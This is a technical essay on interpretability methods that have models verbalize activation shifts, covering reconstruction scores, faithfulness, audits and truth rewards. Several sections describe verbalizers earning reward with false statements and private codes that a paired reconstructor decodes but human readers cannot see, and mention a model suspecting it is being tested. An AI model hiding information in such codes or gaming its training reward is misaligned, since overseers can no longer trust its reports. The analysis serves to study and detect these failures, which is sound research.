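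A verbalizer can earn the same reconstruction reward with false statements as with true ones. Suppose that, after training, the verbalizer swaps the words "strengthened" and "suppressed" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and rewards stay the same, but every claim about which tokens were strengthened or suppressed is reversed. Any other rewriting that the reconstructor can undo also leaves the reward unchanged.

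A complete swap is unlikely, because the verbalizer starts from the teacher's usage and a KL penalty would strongly discourage such a change. A gradual change in meaning seems more plausible. In the "ranks" example, the logit of "the" falls by 1, yet "the" still comes second in the final prediction. If Δ is almost the same vector as h₂₄, a false bullet stating that the layers strengthened "of" and "the" helps the reconstructor estimate Δ's direction, while a correct bullet stating that they suppressed "the" may well mislead it. The false bullet would then earn the higher reward. Over many updates, "strengthened" could come to mean "likely in the final prediction", and both models would earn high rewards using that definition. Hao found that the NLT described tokens as promoted when they were only likely, though the post doesn't establish whether RL or the warm start caused this.

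The KL penalty offers limited protection against such errors, because it discourages unusual wording and a false bullet can be worded exactly like a true one. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims to their NLAs, with a language model as the judge. Checking claims about promoted and suppressed tokens wouldn't require a judge, because Hao's procedure already computes the logit changes for the teacher.

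## What a successful reconstruction shows about an explanation

Joint training rewards the verbalizer only for how closely the reconstructor rebuilds the vector from the explanation. Researchers also use this closeness as the main score for a finished verbalizer. A high score is good evidence that the explanation carries information about the vector. Whether it is evidence of anything else depends on which of at least four things one wants from an explanation.

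### Four properties of an explanation

Take the shift at "the ranks" again, with the invented logit changes from before: "of" rose by 5 and "in" by 2, while "the" fell by 1 and "ranks" by 9. An explanation of this shift is

- plausible if it fits the context, whether or not it is true of the model
- sufficient if a reconstructor can rebuild the shift from it
- true claim by claim if each statement in it is correct on its own
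- faithful if it correctly reports what the model represented or computed.

An explanation can have any of these properties and lack another.

| Explanation | Can have | Can lack | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed "in", because "the ranks of" is the usual phrase. | Plausibility | Truth | The logit of "in" rose. |
| The last word is a plural noun. | Truth | Sufficiency | The same sentence fits countless other positions. |
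| Suppressed "of" and strengthened "ranks". | Sufficiency | Truth | A reconstructor that has learned to reverse the two verbs can still rebuild the shift. |
| Strengthened "of". "The ranks of" is a set phrase. | Truth | Faithfulness | Both statements are correct, but the model may have registered only a plural noun. |
| Copied "of" from an unrelated headline higher up the page. | Faithfulness | Plausibility | It sounds odd, but the model may have done exactly that. |

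Mismatches like these are common. In Hao's audit of 100 explanations, 28 suited the context but were wrong about the tokens, and 28 were right about the tokens but did not suit the context.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is older than verbalizers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who knew how the model reached its prediction wouldn't need one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. A judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend may be worse off than one who reads no explanation.

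An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached its answer.

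They also think that no explanation of a large model will be completely faithful, because every explanation leaves something out. They suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or inputs it is faithful enough to use. For an NLT, that means asking at which positions in a text its explanations can be trusted.

### What Hao measured

Hao tested the NLT on 5,000 shifts that it had not seen in training, once after the warm start and once after RL.

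| Measure | After the warm start | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| Cosine | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| Prediction KL divergence | 5.571 | 2.221 |
| Top-1 agreement | 11.9% | 29.5% |
| Top-5 overlap | 18.2% | 39.6% |

All five measures improved a great deal. FVE and the cosine compare the rebuilt shift with the true one directly. An FVE of 0.503 means the squared error is about half the error from always guessing the average shift. The improvement is smaller without squaring. The rebuilt shift is still about 70% as far from the true one as the average shift is, since √0.497 ≈ 0.70.

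The other three measures test whether the rebuilt shift leads to the same next-token prediction. Hao's post doesn't give the calculation, but the natural way is to add the rebuilt shift to h₀, apply the final normalization and the output matrix, and compare the result with the model's own prediction. Top-1 agreement is then the share of cases where both predictions rank the same token first, which after RL was about 1,475 of the 5,000. Top-5 overlap is presumably the average share of the five most likely tokens that the two predictions have in common, so about two of the five.

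The KL divergence takes all the probabilities into account. If Hao used natural logarithms and took the model's own prediction as P, a divergence of 2.221 means that the rebuilt prediction gives the model's favored tokens, on a geometric average, about a ninth of the probability the model gave them. After the warm start, the fraction was about 1/260.

The pair recovers half the variance but gets the top token right less than a third of the time. This can happen because FVE weights errors in all directions equally, while the choice between "of" and "in" may depend on a small part of the vector, the part that matters most for explaining a next-token prediction.

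### How a cosine of 0.667 can go with an FVE of 0.119

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The same reconstructions have a cosine of 0.667, which looks like a decent start by that standard, and an FVE of 0.119, which looks close to failure.

This is probably because the shifts have a large part in common. Suppose there were only two possible shifts, (3, 4) and (3, −4), and they occurred equally often. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned their average, (3, 0), would have an FVE of 0. But the cosine between (3, 0) and either shift would be 0.6, because both shifts have the same first coordinate.

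Hao's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the common part is. A reconstructor with well-trained outputs should return the average of all the shifts that an explanation is compatible with. In that case, and if the shifts have similar lengths,

cos² ≈ 1 − (squared error) / (average squared length of a shift)

After the warm start, the error of 3.810 and cosine of 0.667 give the shifts an average squared length of 6.9. After RL, the error of 2.150 and cosine of 0.818 give 6.5. Subtracting the variance of 4.33 leaves 2.5 and 2.2 for the squared length of the average shift. The cosine between the average shift and a typical shift is therefore √(2.5/6.9) or √(2.2/6.5), both about 0.6.

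So always answering with the average shift would probably have scored about 0.6, and the warm-started pair barely beat that. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, corrects for this kind of effect by rescaling the cosine:

corrected score = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

Dingeto's floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and mismatched activations. If we use 0.6 as a stand-in for that floor, Hao's two cosines become 0.17 and 0.55, close to the two FVEs. This removes the apparent conflict, and the improvement during RL looks real.

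### The missing baselines

Hao's post doesn't report the average shift's scores on the other measures, and they are hard to guess. The average shift would lead to almost the same prediction everywhere, perhaps a comma or "the". Such tokens are often a language model's first choice, especially where it is unsure, so predicting them everywhere would produce some top-1 agreement. This may account for a good deal of the 11.9% agreement after the warm start.

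Another useful test would be to give the reconstructor an explanation written for a different shift. If the scores hardly fell, the reconstructor would be relying on what all explanations have in common.

The most informative comparison would reconstruct the shift from the last few words of the text, without the verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing ran this kind of comparison for an NLA that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. They therefore trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so copied text alone was enough to get most of that NLA's score. Without the same test for an NLT, we can't tell whether Hao's 0.503 is better or worse than what a short quotation would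 achieve.

Comparing it with the FVEs of NLAs is also risky. On Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got FVEs of 0.3–0.4 from the warm start and 0.6–0.8 by the end of training. Hao's scores are lower at both stages, but the models differ enormously in size, and Hao scored shifts at their original length, whereas NLAs work with rescaled activations.

### Identifying a vector without explaining it

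Suppose the baselines came out well and the FVE rose to 0.9. Šekrst and Geld argue that even this wouldn't show that the explanations explain anything. Their argument is about NLAs, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs text that picks it out from other activations. It doesn't need to know what the activation does in the model.
2. An NLA's explanation often does both. In their example, it describes an activation that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation and the second characterizes its role.
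3. The score depends only on the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. A characterizing clause can therefore change the score only by moving the rebuilt vector.
4. A false characterization can leave the rebuilt vector just as close as a true one does. If the NLA had written that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the vector.
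5. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it.

So a good reconstruction doesn't confirm the characterizing clause. Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and hypothesized that it represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When they replaced the Texas component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment could have shown that the hypothesis was wrong.

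The argument is valid but limited. Premises 1 and 3 follow from how an NLA works, and premise 5 is a reasonable definition. The conclusion depends mainly on premise 4, which is only a claim about what can happen. If false characterizations nearly always moved the rebuilt vector further from the original, a high score would still be decent evidence that an explanation is true, though never proof.

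Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the context did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. The differences were noisy. Šekrst and Geld read the result as support for their view that a false claim near the topic helps because it points to roughly the right region, and that true claims help most because they are usually nearest. They also note that all the deleted claims were about the input text, whereas their argument concerns claims about what the model was doing.

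Dingeto used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced claims in its explanations with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The NLA's corrected reconstruction score was high, at 0.84, but only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction when replaced. The true share is probably higher, since the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing whole explanations did little damage to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it. The score seems to depend much more on the gist of an explanation than on its details.

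Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, supports the argument in two ways. One is a proof that generalizes the example of the reversed verbs. If the verbalizer V applies a reversible rewriting σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor R undoes it, the two cancel and every reconstruction score stays the same:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Denamganaï is careful to add that truth and reconstruction may still go together in the NLAs that training actually produces.

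The other is an experiment that measures identification and truth separately. A language model wrote a short, true account of each of about a hundred real conversations. In one version of the test, the wrong options were true accounts of other conversations, so an explanation only had to show which conversation the activation came from. In the second, the wrong options were copies of the right account, edited to include one or two false details. Denamganaï scored each method on a scale where 0% is the result with a shuffled, irrelevant explanation and 100% is a perfect ranking.

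With the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, methods that used the explanation, or the activation together with the NLA's reconstructor, scored 58–74% at finding the right conversation. But a language model that used the explanations to tell the true account from the edited ones scored 12%, and about 25% with an NLA for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge scored 92–100% when given the conversation. Some of the missing details may never have been in the activation, in which case their omission isn't a fault in the verbalizer. Even so, an explanation can be good enough to identify an activation and still be of little use for checking a specific claim.

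An explanation can also support good reconstruction without being plausible. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA whose warm start used implausible statements ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normally trained one.

The argument applies to an NLT with one complication, which is that naming the tokens that rose both describes what the layers did and helps identify the shift. A good reconstruction could therefore lend some support to "strengthened 'of'", as long as the two models use "strengthened" in its ordinary sense. It does not support "because the model recognized a set phrase" if the reconstructor can rebuild the shift equally well from "of" alone.

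### Testing for hidden codes

An explanation could also be sufficient because the verbalizer conveys information in ways no reader would notice, such as odd word choices or the order of its bullets, and the reconstructor learns to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting explanations and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing an explanation, or translating it into French, which changes nearly every token, should destroy a code that depends on exact wording. Shuffling the bullets should destroy one that depends on order.

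All three lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Two harsher rewrites lowered it much more. In one, a language model removed contradictory claims, and in the other it shortened the explanation to two or three sentences. The researchers don't regard this as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. That is fair, but the effect of removing contradictions is still a little worrying, because at least one of any two contradictory claims is false, and the reconstructor may well have been using some of the false ones.

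These tests indicate that most of the information in NLA explanations lies in the ordinary meaning of the text, where a person can find it. They don't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because translating a false account of what an activation does into French doesn't make it true.

Paraphrasing or translating the explanation would also fail to catch a code that uses false content. For example, a verbalizer might name the wrong king whenever a text is about a certain decade, and the reconstructor might learn what the name stands for. A paraphrase or translation would keep the wrong king, so the reconstruction would still work. Dingeto found such codes in a small artificial setting, where short texts followed fixed templates and every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. Dingeto then tested a second reconstructor that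 had never trained with the verbalizer. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims had mattered to the original reconstructor, but only 8–23% mattered to the new one, while true claims still mattered to both.

Denamganaï made a similar swap with full-size NLAs. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with the Qwen NLA's explanations as Qwen's own did, so there was no sign of a private code. With the Gemma NLA's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's in some of the tests, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed a few conventions of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that private codes would probably appear eventually if an NLA were trained hard enough, though they have not seen this in their runs.

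Hao's post reports no test of this kind for the NLT. Paraphrasing the bullets would be easy, but using a second reconstructor would be more informative. A shift in the meaning of "strengthened" is a code in the bullets' content rather than their wording, so no paraphrase would remove it.

### When the reward rises and the explanations get worse

Training an NLA to reconstruct better can improve its explanations in some respects but not others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew roughly what an explanation should mention. Scores on all five tasks rose along with FVE, though some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. This NLA also had the lowest FVE of the three throughout and still did best on four of the five tasks, so FVE is a poor guide when comparing NLAs for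 different models. As training continued, the writing got steadily worse, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) likewise scores usefulness, confabulation and writing quality separately as an NLA learns to reconstruct better.

Bazzani and Mossing followed training more closely. They trained four versions of the NLA three times each, for 500 RL updates, and tested all twelve runs along the way. All four versions had to rebuild Qwen3-8B's activations after layer 24. The standard version read only that layer, while the other three read layers 8 to 35. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 updates. After that the scores went different ways:

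| Test | What an explanation had to reveal | After the first 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | A word the model had been trained to keep secret | Mostly kept improving |
| Steering | A concept the researchers had added to the activations | Mostly kept improving |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| Blog author age | The age group of a blog's author | Flat |
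| Historical period | The era of a book written between 1700 and 1920 | Declined |
| Mathematics | A technique for solving a problem that the model answered without written steps | Declined |

The reconstruction reward kept rising throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that where scores declined, the activation contained the information but the reward didn't favor including it. An explanation has limited space, and stating a book's era may help less in rebuilding the activation than adding a few words about the current sentence. Where scores stayed flat, they think the activations may contain little more to report.

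For the mathematics score, the judge checked whether an explanation mentioned a technique, such as Vieta's formulas, that would plausibly lead from the problem to the model's answer. Nobody established that the model had used the technique, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms the score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The decline in the historical period score is stronger evidence because the period has a known right answer.

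Hao compares only two points, the end of the warm start and the end of RL, and reports a single audit of 100 explanations. All five reconstruction measures improved between those points, but it is unknown whether the explanations themselves improved or were best somewhere in between.

### Generating examples instead of descriptions

Much of the problem arises because the reconstructor is a trained model that can learn to use false or private wording. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained reconstructor. Given a vector, its verbalizer writes a new piece of text that should produce a similar vector when the original model processes it, rather than a description of the vector. Anyone can check the result by running the model on the text.

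For a vector v and a generated text x, the score is

s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the model's activation at token t of the new text. RL rewards the verbalizer for raising this score. The model under study stays frozen, so it can't adapt to the verbalizer the way a reconstructor can.

One test prompt described a large mammal that appears on a state flag and whose name rhymes with "chair". The verbalizer turned the activation at the end of the prompt into a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. The prompt never mentions a bear, so the word must have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own guess. The reconstruction check shows only that the new sentence leads to a similar activation.

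The method rebuilds activations well. On Qwen3.6-27B, a single generated text reached an average cosine of 0.80 with the target, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in 10 million tokens of ordinary text reached 0.60, and an NLA's explanations, fed to the model as if they were examples, reached 0.64–0.74. De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtracted the average activation before computing these cosines, which removes the common part that probably inflates Hao's 0.667.

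Examples aren't clearly better than descriptions for finding out what an activation contains. In prompts like the one about the bear, where the answer depends on an unstated link, at least one of eight generated examples named the link in 50% of cases. NLA explanations named it in 81.5%, though they were about four times as long. The examples also tend to resemble one another. When a language model used them to describe what activates a feature, its descriptions covered 38% of the passages that activate it, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from ordinary text.

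An example shows that a certain text produces a certain vector, but the reader still has to work out which aspect of the text is responsible. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also don't claim that the score is impossible to game, since a verbalizer might output nonsense that happens to produce the right activation.

Nobody seems to have trained such a verbalizer on output shifts, but its explanations could be checked the same way, by running the model on the generated text, subtracting h₀ from h₂₄, and comparing the result with the original shift. At "the ranks", several generated texts might also help show whether the set phrase matters, which a list of tokens leaves open. It probably does if the texts that reproduce the shift all end in phrases like "rose through the ranks". If "the roofs" and "the members" work equally well, the model may have detected only a plural noun.

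## Checking the claims against the model's own scores

Some of an NLT's claims can be tested without a reconstructor. One example is the claim that the layers strengthened "of" at "the ranks". Anyone with the model can check this by using the logit lens to compare the logits for "of" at both ends of the network. Everyone who uses the same model and text will get the same numbers, apart from rounding.

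A claim about what a model believes can't be checked against the model's scores in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without writing so, and they concede that nobody can observe the belief itself. They could only change the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate at which the NLA mentioned testing fell or stayed level in all eleven. This is some evidence that the mentions follow the belief, but it can't show whether any one explanation is right. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time, but they were judging whether an explanation referred to a test, which is much easier to settle than whether the model suspected one.

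A single NLT explanation can mix claims that differ a great deal in this respect. Here are four that it might make about the invented "ranks" example:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The layers strengthened "of". | Compare the two logits (+5, so true). |
| "Of" is now the likeliest next token. | Read the final probabilities (93.5%, so true). |
| The text is about athletics. | Read the text. |
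| The model took "ranks" to mean membership, not military grades. | No direct check. It takes experiments on the model. |

### Hao's audit

Hao sampled 100 explanations from the NLT and checked whether each predicted continuation was plausible in context and whether each claim about which tokens the layers promoted and suppressed was correct.

| | Tokens right | Tokens wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
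| Plausible | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Implausible | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

An explanation can be right about the tokens and still contain an implausible prediction about what comes next. For example, in a text about school sports, "Strengthened 'of', suppressed 'ranks', and prepared to name an infantry regiment" would be implausible about the regiment even if it were right about "of" and "ranks".

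Each criterion held in 48 of the 100 cases. If the two were unrelated, both would hold in about 23% of cases (0.48 × 0.48), and they did in 20%. The token claims were right in 42% of the plausible explanations (20 of 48) and 54% of the implausible ones (28 of 52).

Plausible explanations were 12 percentage points less accurate than the rest in this sample, but that doesn't establish that they are less accurate in general. The standard error is about 10 points, and if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur in roughly one sample in five. The 95% interval runs from 7 points more accurate to 32 points less accurate. So plausibility was no guide to token accuracy here, and if it does help, it probably doesn't help much. Keeping only the plausible explanations would have discarded 28 of the 48 with correct token claims, and most of those kept would have been wrong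 about the tokens.

The joint success rate of 20% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%. That interval reflects only the chance variation in which explanations Hao drew.

### What the audit leaves open

The 48% score for the token claims is hard to judge because Hao's post doesn't say how it scored explanations that got only some tokens right. If each explanation named four tokens, all four had to be right, and errors were independent, then an accuracy of 83% per token would give 48% overall, and coin flips would give 6%. If each explanation named a single token, coin flips would get 50%, and the NLT would have done no better.

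Coin flips may also be too weak a baseline. The claim "suppressed the current word" is probably true at almost every position, because the early reading mostly identifies that word. A fixed sentence written without looking at the shift might score quite well. Hao reports no such baseline.

The post doesn't mention a second rater either. That matters little for the logits but a lot for plausibility, where reasonable people can disagree. Hao gives no counts by type of context, so the observation that the NLT did best in places like constrained continuations is an impression from reading. All of the results come from one very small model.

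Plausibility is also a slightly odd requirement. A model with half a billion parameters sometimes makes strange predictions, and a faithful explanation of a strange prediction will look implausible. Hao's criterion counts such an explanation as a failure. A better test would be whether the continuation that the NLT predicts is among the model's own top tokens, which can be checked exactly from the final logits.

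A larger audit would help with most of these problems. Detecting a 12-point gap reliably would take around 500 explanations, and Hao already has 5,000 held-out shifts. A program could score the token claims for all of them.

### Claims about the text

To check the explanations from their Opus 4.6 NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on passages such as one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each explanation into checkable claims about the passage and compared each claim with the text. The researchers describe Haiku as a generally reliable judge, though it sometimes misclassified claims.

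Claims about themes, such as that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, were correct more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. One false claim from the NLA was that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Those are the dynasty's official annals, so the activation may have encoded them, in which case the claim was true of the model even though it was false of the text.

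The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim from the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more often true. In practice, the researchers look for recurring themes in NLA explanations and give little weight to a detail that appears only once.

This advice applies only partly to NLTs. A topic should persist from one token to the next, but the promoted tokens should change. The layers promote "of" at "ranks" and something quite different one position earlier, at "the". An NLT that listed the same promoted tokens at ten neighboring positions would probably be wrong at most of them.

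We also don't know how well either rule works for claims about what a model is doing, because the study covers only claims about the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* has the same restriction. Its judge model compared explanations from four released NLAs with the source texts and classified 76–93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted. This count excludes predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation, which make up most of what an NLT writes.

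The same explanations were still useful. A judge model given only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. When the researchers trained their own NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but individual cases were so noisy that they call this only a weak check on single claims. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* describes an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B in which about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the text. Replacing these details with others of the same type cut FVE by 0.219,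 while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the details cut it by only 0.072, so the reconstructor was relying heavily on details that were mostly unsupported.

This looks inconsistent with Dingeto's finding that only about 2% of specific claims mattered to a Qwen2.5-7B NLA. But Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the post changed all the specifics in an explanation together. Both results could hold if many details each contribute very little. Either way, a small drop in reconstruction after changing one claim is little evidence of whether that claim is true.

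### Rewarding true claims

If reconstruction doesn't favor the truth, training can reward it separately. The same post adds a very simple reward, the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the source text. If the NLA writes "Jake" and "17" and the text contains only "Jake", it gets 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. So the false details had helped the reconstructor but weren't necessary, and true ones could replace them. The score has obvious loopholes, though, because a verbalizer can raise it by copying names from the text or leaving out uncertain ones.

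Bazzani and Mossing used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge. It received the text up to the activation, four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens each, and the group of explanations to compare. It scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy, checking claims about the text against the text and claims about what comes next against the continuations. With s as the judge's score, the addition to the reconstruction reward was

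0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

so a perfect explanation gained 0.0213 and the worst possible one lost the same amount. This looks tiny, but it accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

Bazzani and Mossing first applied this kind of supervision throughout training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the NLA had stopped making specific claims. For example, one text came from the announcement of a Korean-language event at Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The supervised one described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but much less informative.

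To discourage vagueness, Bazzani and Mossing instructed the judge in the final version to give almost no credit for vague statements and a lot for specific correct ones. But the judge was also told to penalize errors heavily, so a verbalizer that is usually wrong about details still scores better by leaving them out. They therefore trained for 500 updates without the reward and added it only for a final 50. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while the average vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

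The one clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. This may be because such a concept is in the activation but not in the text, and the judge rewards claims that agree with the text. A reward for factual accuracy can therefore make explanations describe the model's input more and the model itself less. The judge's instructions neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state.

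Omission also explains much of the apparent honesty in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Its verbalizer first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions from that text. The researchers trained the verbalizer to prefer reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On short clinical summaries, it invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for verbalizers that answer questions directly, but it gave the right name in only 3%. Before the preference training, it had invented names in only 6% of cases, so the improvement over the other verbalizers must have come from another part of the design.

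Dingeto had less success rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but individual claims showed no improvement in a separate audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Changing how the explanations are trained can also reduce false claims, without checking any facts. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the explanation to remove the noise, rather than produce the activation from the text alone. The verbalizer is rewarded more when its text helps at many noise levels. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted on the three models tested, but the share fell from 78–84% with ordinary training to 61–73%, and the explanations were about as useful.

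### What an automatic check of token claims would need

Nearly all these checks depend on a language model's judgment. Denamganaï notes that *How robust are natural language autoencoders* doesn't address whether its judge validly measured plausibility. Claims about tokens can avoid this problem, and researchers already use logit changes to describe features, which are directions in a model's activations that each seem to represent a single concept. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) amplifies a feature, records the average change in every token's logit, and gives the most affected tokens to a model that writes a description. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores feature descriptions by how well they match the feature's measured effect on the output.

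An NLT needs no amplification, because the two sets of logits already exist. Turning sentences into claims that a program can test is harder. "Strengthened 'of'" is easy to test, except that many vocabularies have separate tokens for "of" with and without a space before it. A longer word may consist of several tokens, only one of which can come next. Hao also found that the NLT often recovers only coarse information, such as "prepare for a noun". To test such a claim, the program would need a list of the tokens that count as nouns. The simplest solution is to have the verbalizer end each explanation with a line in a fixed format, listing the tokens it identifies as promoted and suppressed.

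The check also needs a definition of "promoted". A token could count as promoted if its logit rises, or if its logit change ranks in the top 1% of all changes, which would still include about 1,500 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Rank has the advantage that it stays the same when the same number is added to every logit, which doesn't affect the prediction but can reverse the sign of a change. If most logits fell by 3 and the logit for "the" fell by 1, "the" would rank near the top despite the decrease. Reporting results under both definitions would show how many of the errors in Hao's audit depend on the definition.

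Accuracy alone would reward the cautious wording that Bazzani and Mossing ran into, so the score should also measure what an explanation leaves out. In the "ranks" example, the largest rise was for "of" and the largest fall for "ranks". Using the sign of the logit change:

| Explanation | Claims that are right | Largest changes named |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened "of" and "the", suppressed "ranks" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
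| Suppressed "ranks" | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Strengthened "of", suppressed "ranks" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The short explanation in the middle is perfectly accurate and nearly worthless, since something like it is true almost everywhere.

One can get a chance baseline by scoring each explanation against the shift from a different position. Positions with the same current word would make the hardest comparison, because an explanation that only identifies that word would score equally well on both. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* uses a similar comparison for NLAs, with pairs of texts like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Most of the difference between right and wrong explanations arose because the wrong ones misled the judge, so the right ones helped much less than the difference suggests. It is therefore worth including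 a second baseline that uses the same explanation for every shift.

Once such a check exists, it could be added to the training reward with almost no extra compute. But the verbalizer receives only Δ, which doesn't fully determine which logits rose, so it would partly learn to guess better. Giving it h₀ as well would remove that limit, and Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs already read 28 layers at once. A reward for naming the right tokens also wouldn't train the verbalizer to give the right reason, so an NLT could become perfectly reliable about "of" and still be wrong that the model recognized a set phrase.

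## Where explanations tend to be right: constrained continuations, topic shifts and established topics

Only 20 of the 100 explanations in Hao's audit passed both checks. Hao lists four kinds of position where the NLT did best: few continuations are reasonable, the text moves from one section to the next, one narrow topic has come up repeatedly, or the promoted tokens are related to one another.

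These are one author's qualitative observations, without a success rate for any of the four conditions. Splitting the audit by condition would have given imprecise estimates, because with 25 explanations per condition, a 95% interval would extend about 20 percentage points either side of the measured rate. The conditions are better treated as hypotheses, and all four can be defined precisely enough to test.

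### Constrained continuations

Hao gives two examples of text with few reasonable continuations. After "ranks", the prediction shifted toward "of", and in a list of pizza sizes, it shifted from numbers toward "inch".

The entropy of the model's final prediction is a natural measure of how constrained a position is. It becomes easier to interpret as an exponential, because e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy H. Four tokens at 25% each have an entropy of 1.39, and e^1.39 is 4. Here are three invented predictions, the first of them from the four-token example used earlier:

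| Text so far | Prediction | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the ranks" | "of" 93.5%, "the" 4.7%, "in" 1.7%, "ranks" 0.1% | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| "Pizza sizes: 10 inch, 12" | "inch" 70%, a hyphen 20%, "in" 5%, a quotation mark 5% | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| "The meeting is on March" | each number from 1 to 31 about 3.2%, "the" 2% | 3.46 | 32 |

If we call a position constrained when the equivalent number is below 3, the first two qualify but the date does not. This cutoff is arbitrary, and a study could instead take the quarter of positions with the lowest entropy. Either way, the study should use only the final prediction, because the early reading mostly identifies the current token.

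Entropy measures how certain the model is, whereas Hao's word "reasonable" seems to refer to the text. A small model stuck repeating a phrase, for example, may be almost certain of its next token even where a reader would see dozens of reasonable options. The model's own certainty is the better criterion for explaining the model.

A verbalizer might do well here for at least two reasons. First, when one token dominates, the final vector has to line up much better with that token's row in the output matrix than with any other row. If the output shift is nearly the same as this vector, as estimated earlier, the verbalizer only has to identify one strongly marked token. Second, the NLT's tendency to describe likely tokens as promoted causes less error. In the "ranks" example, it leads to a mistake about "the", a minor part of the prediction, but not about "of".

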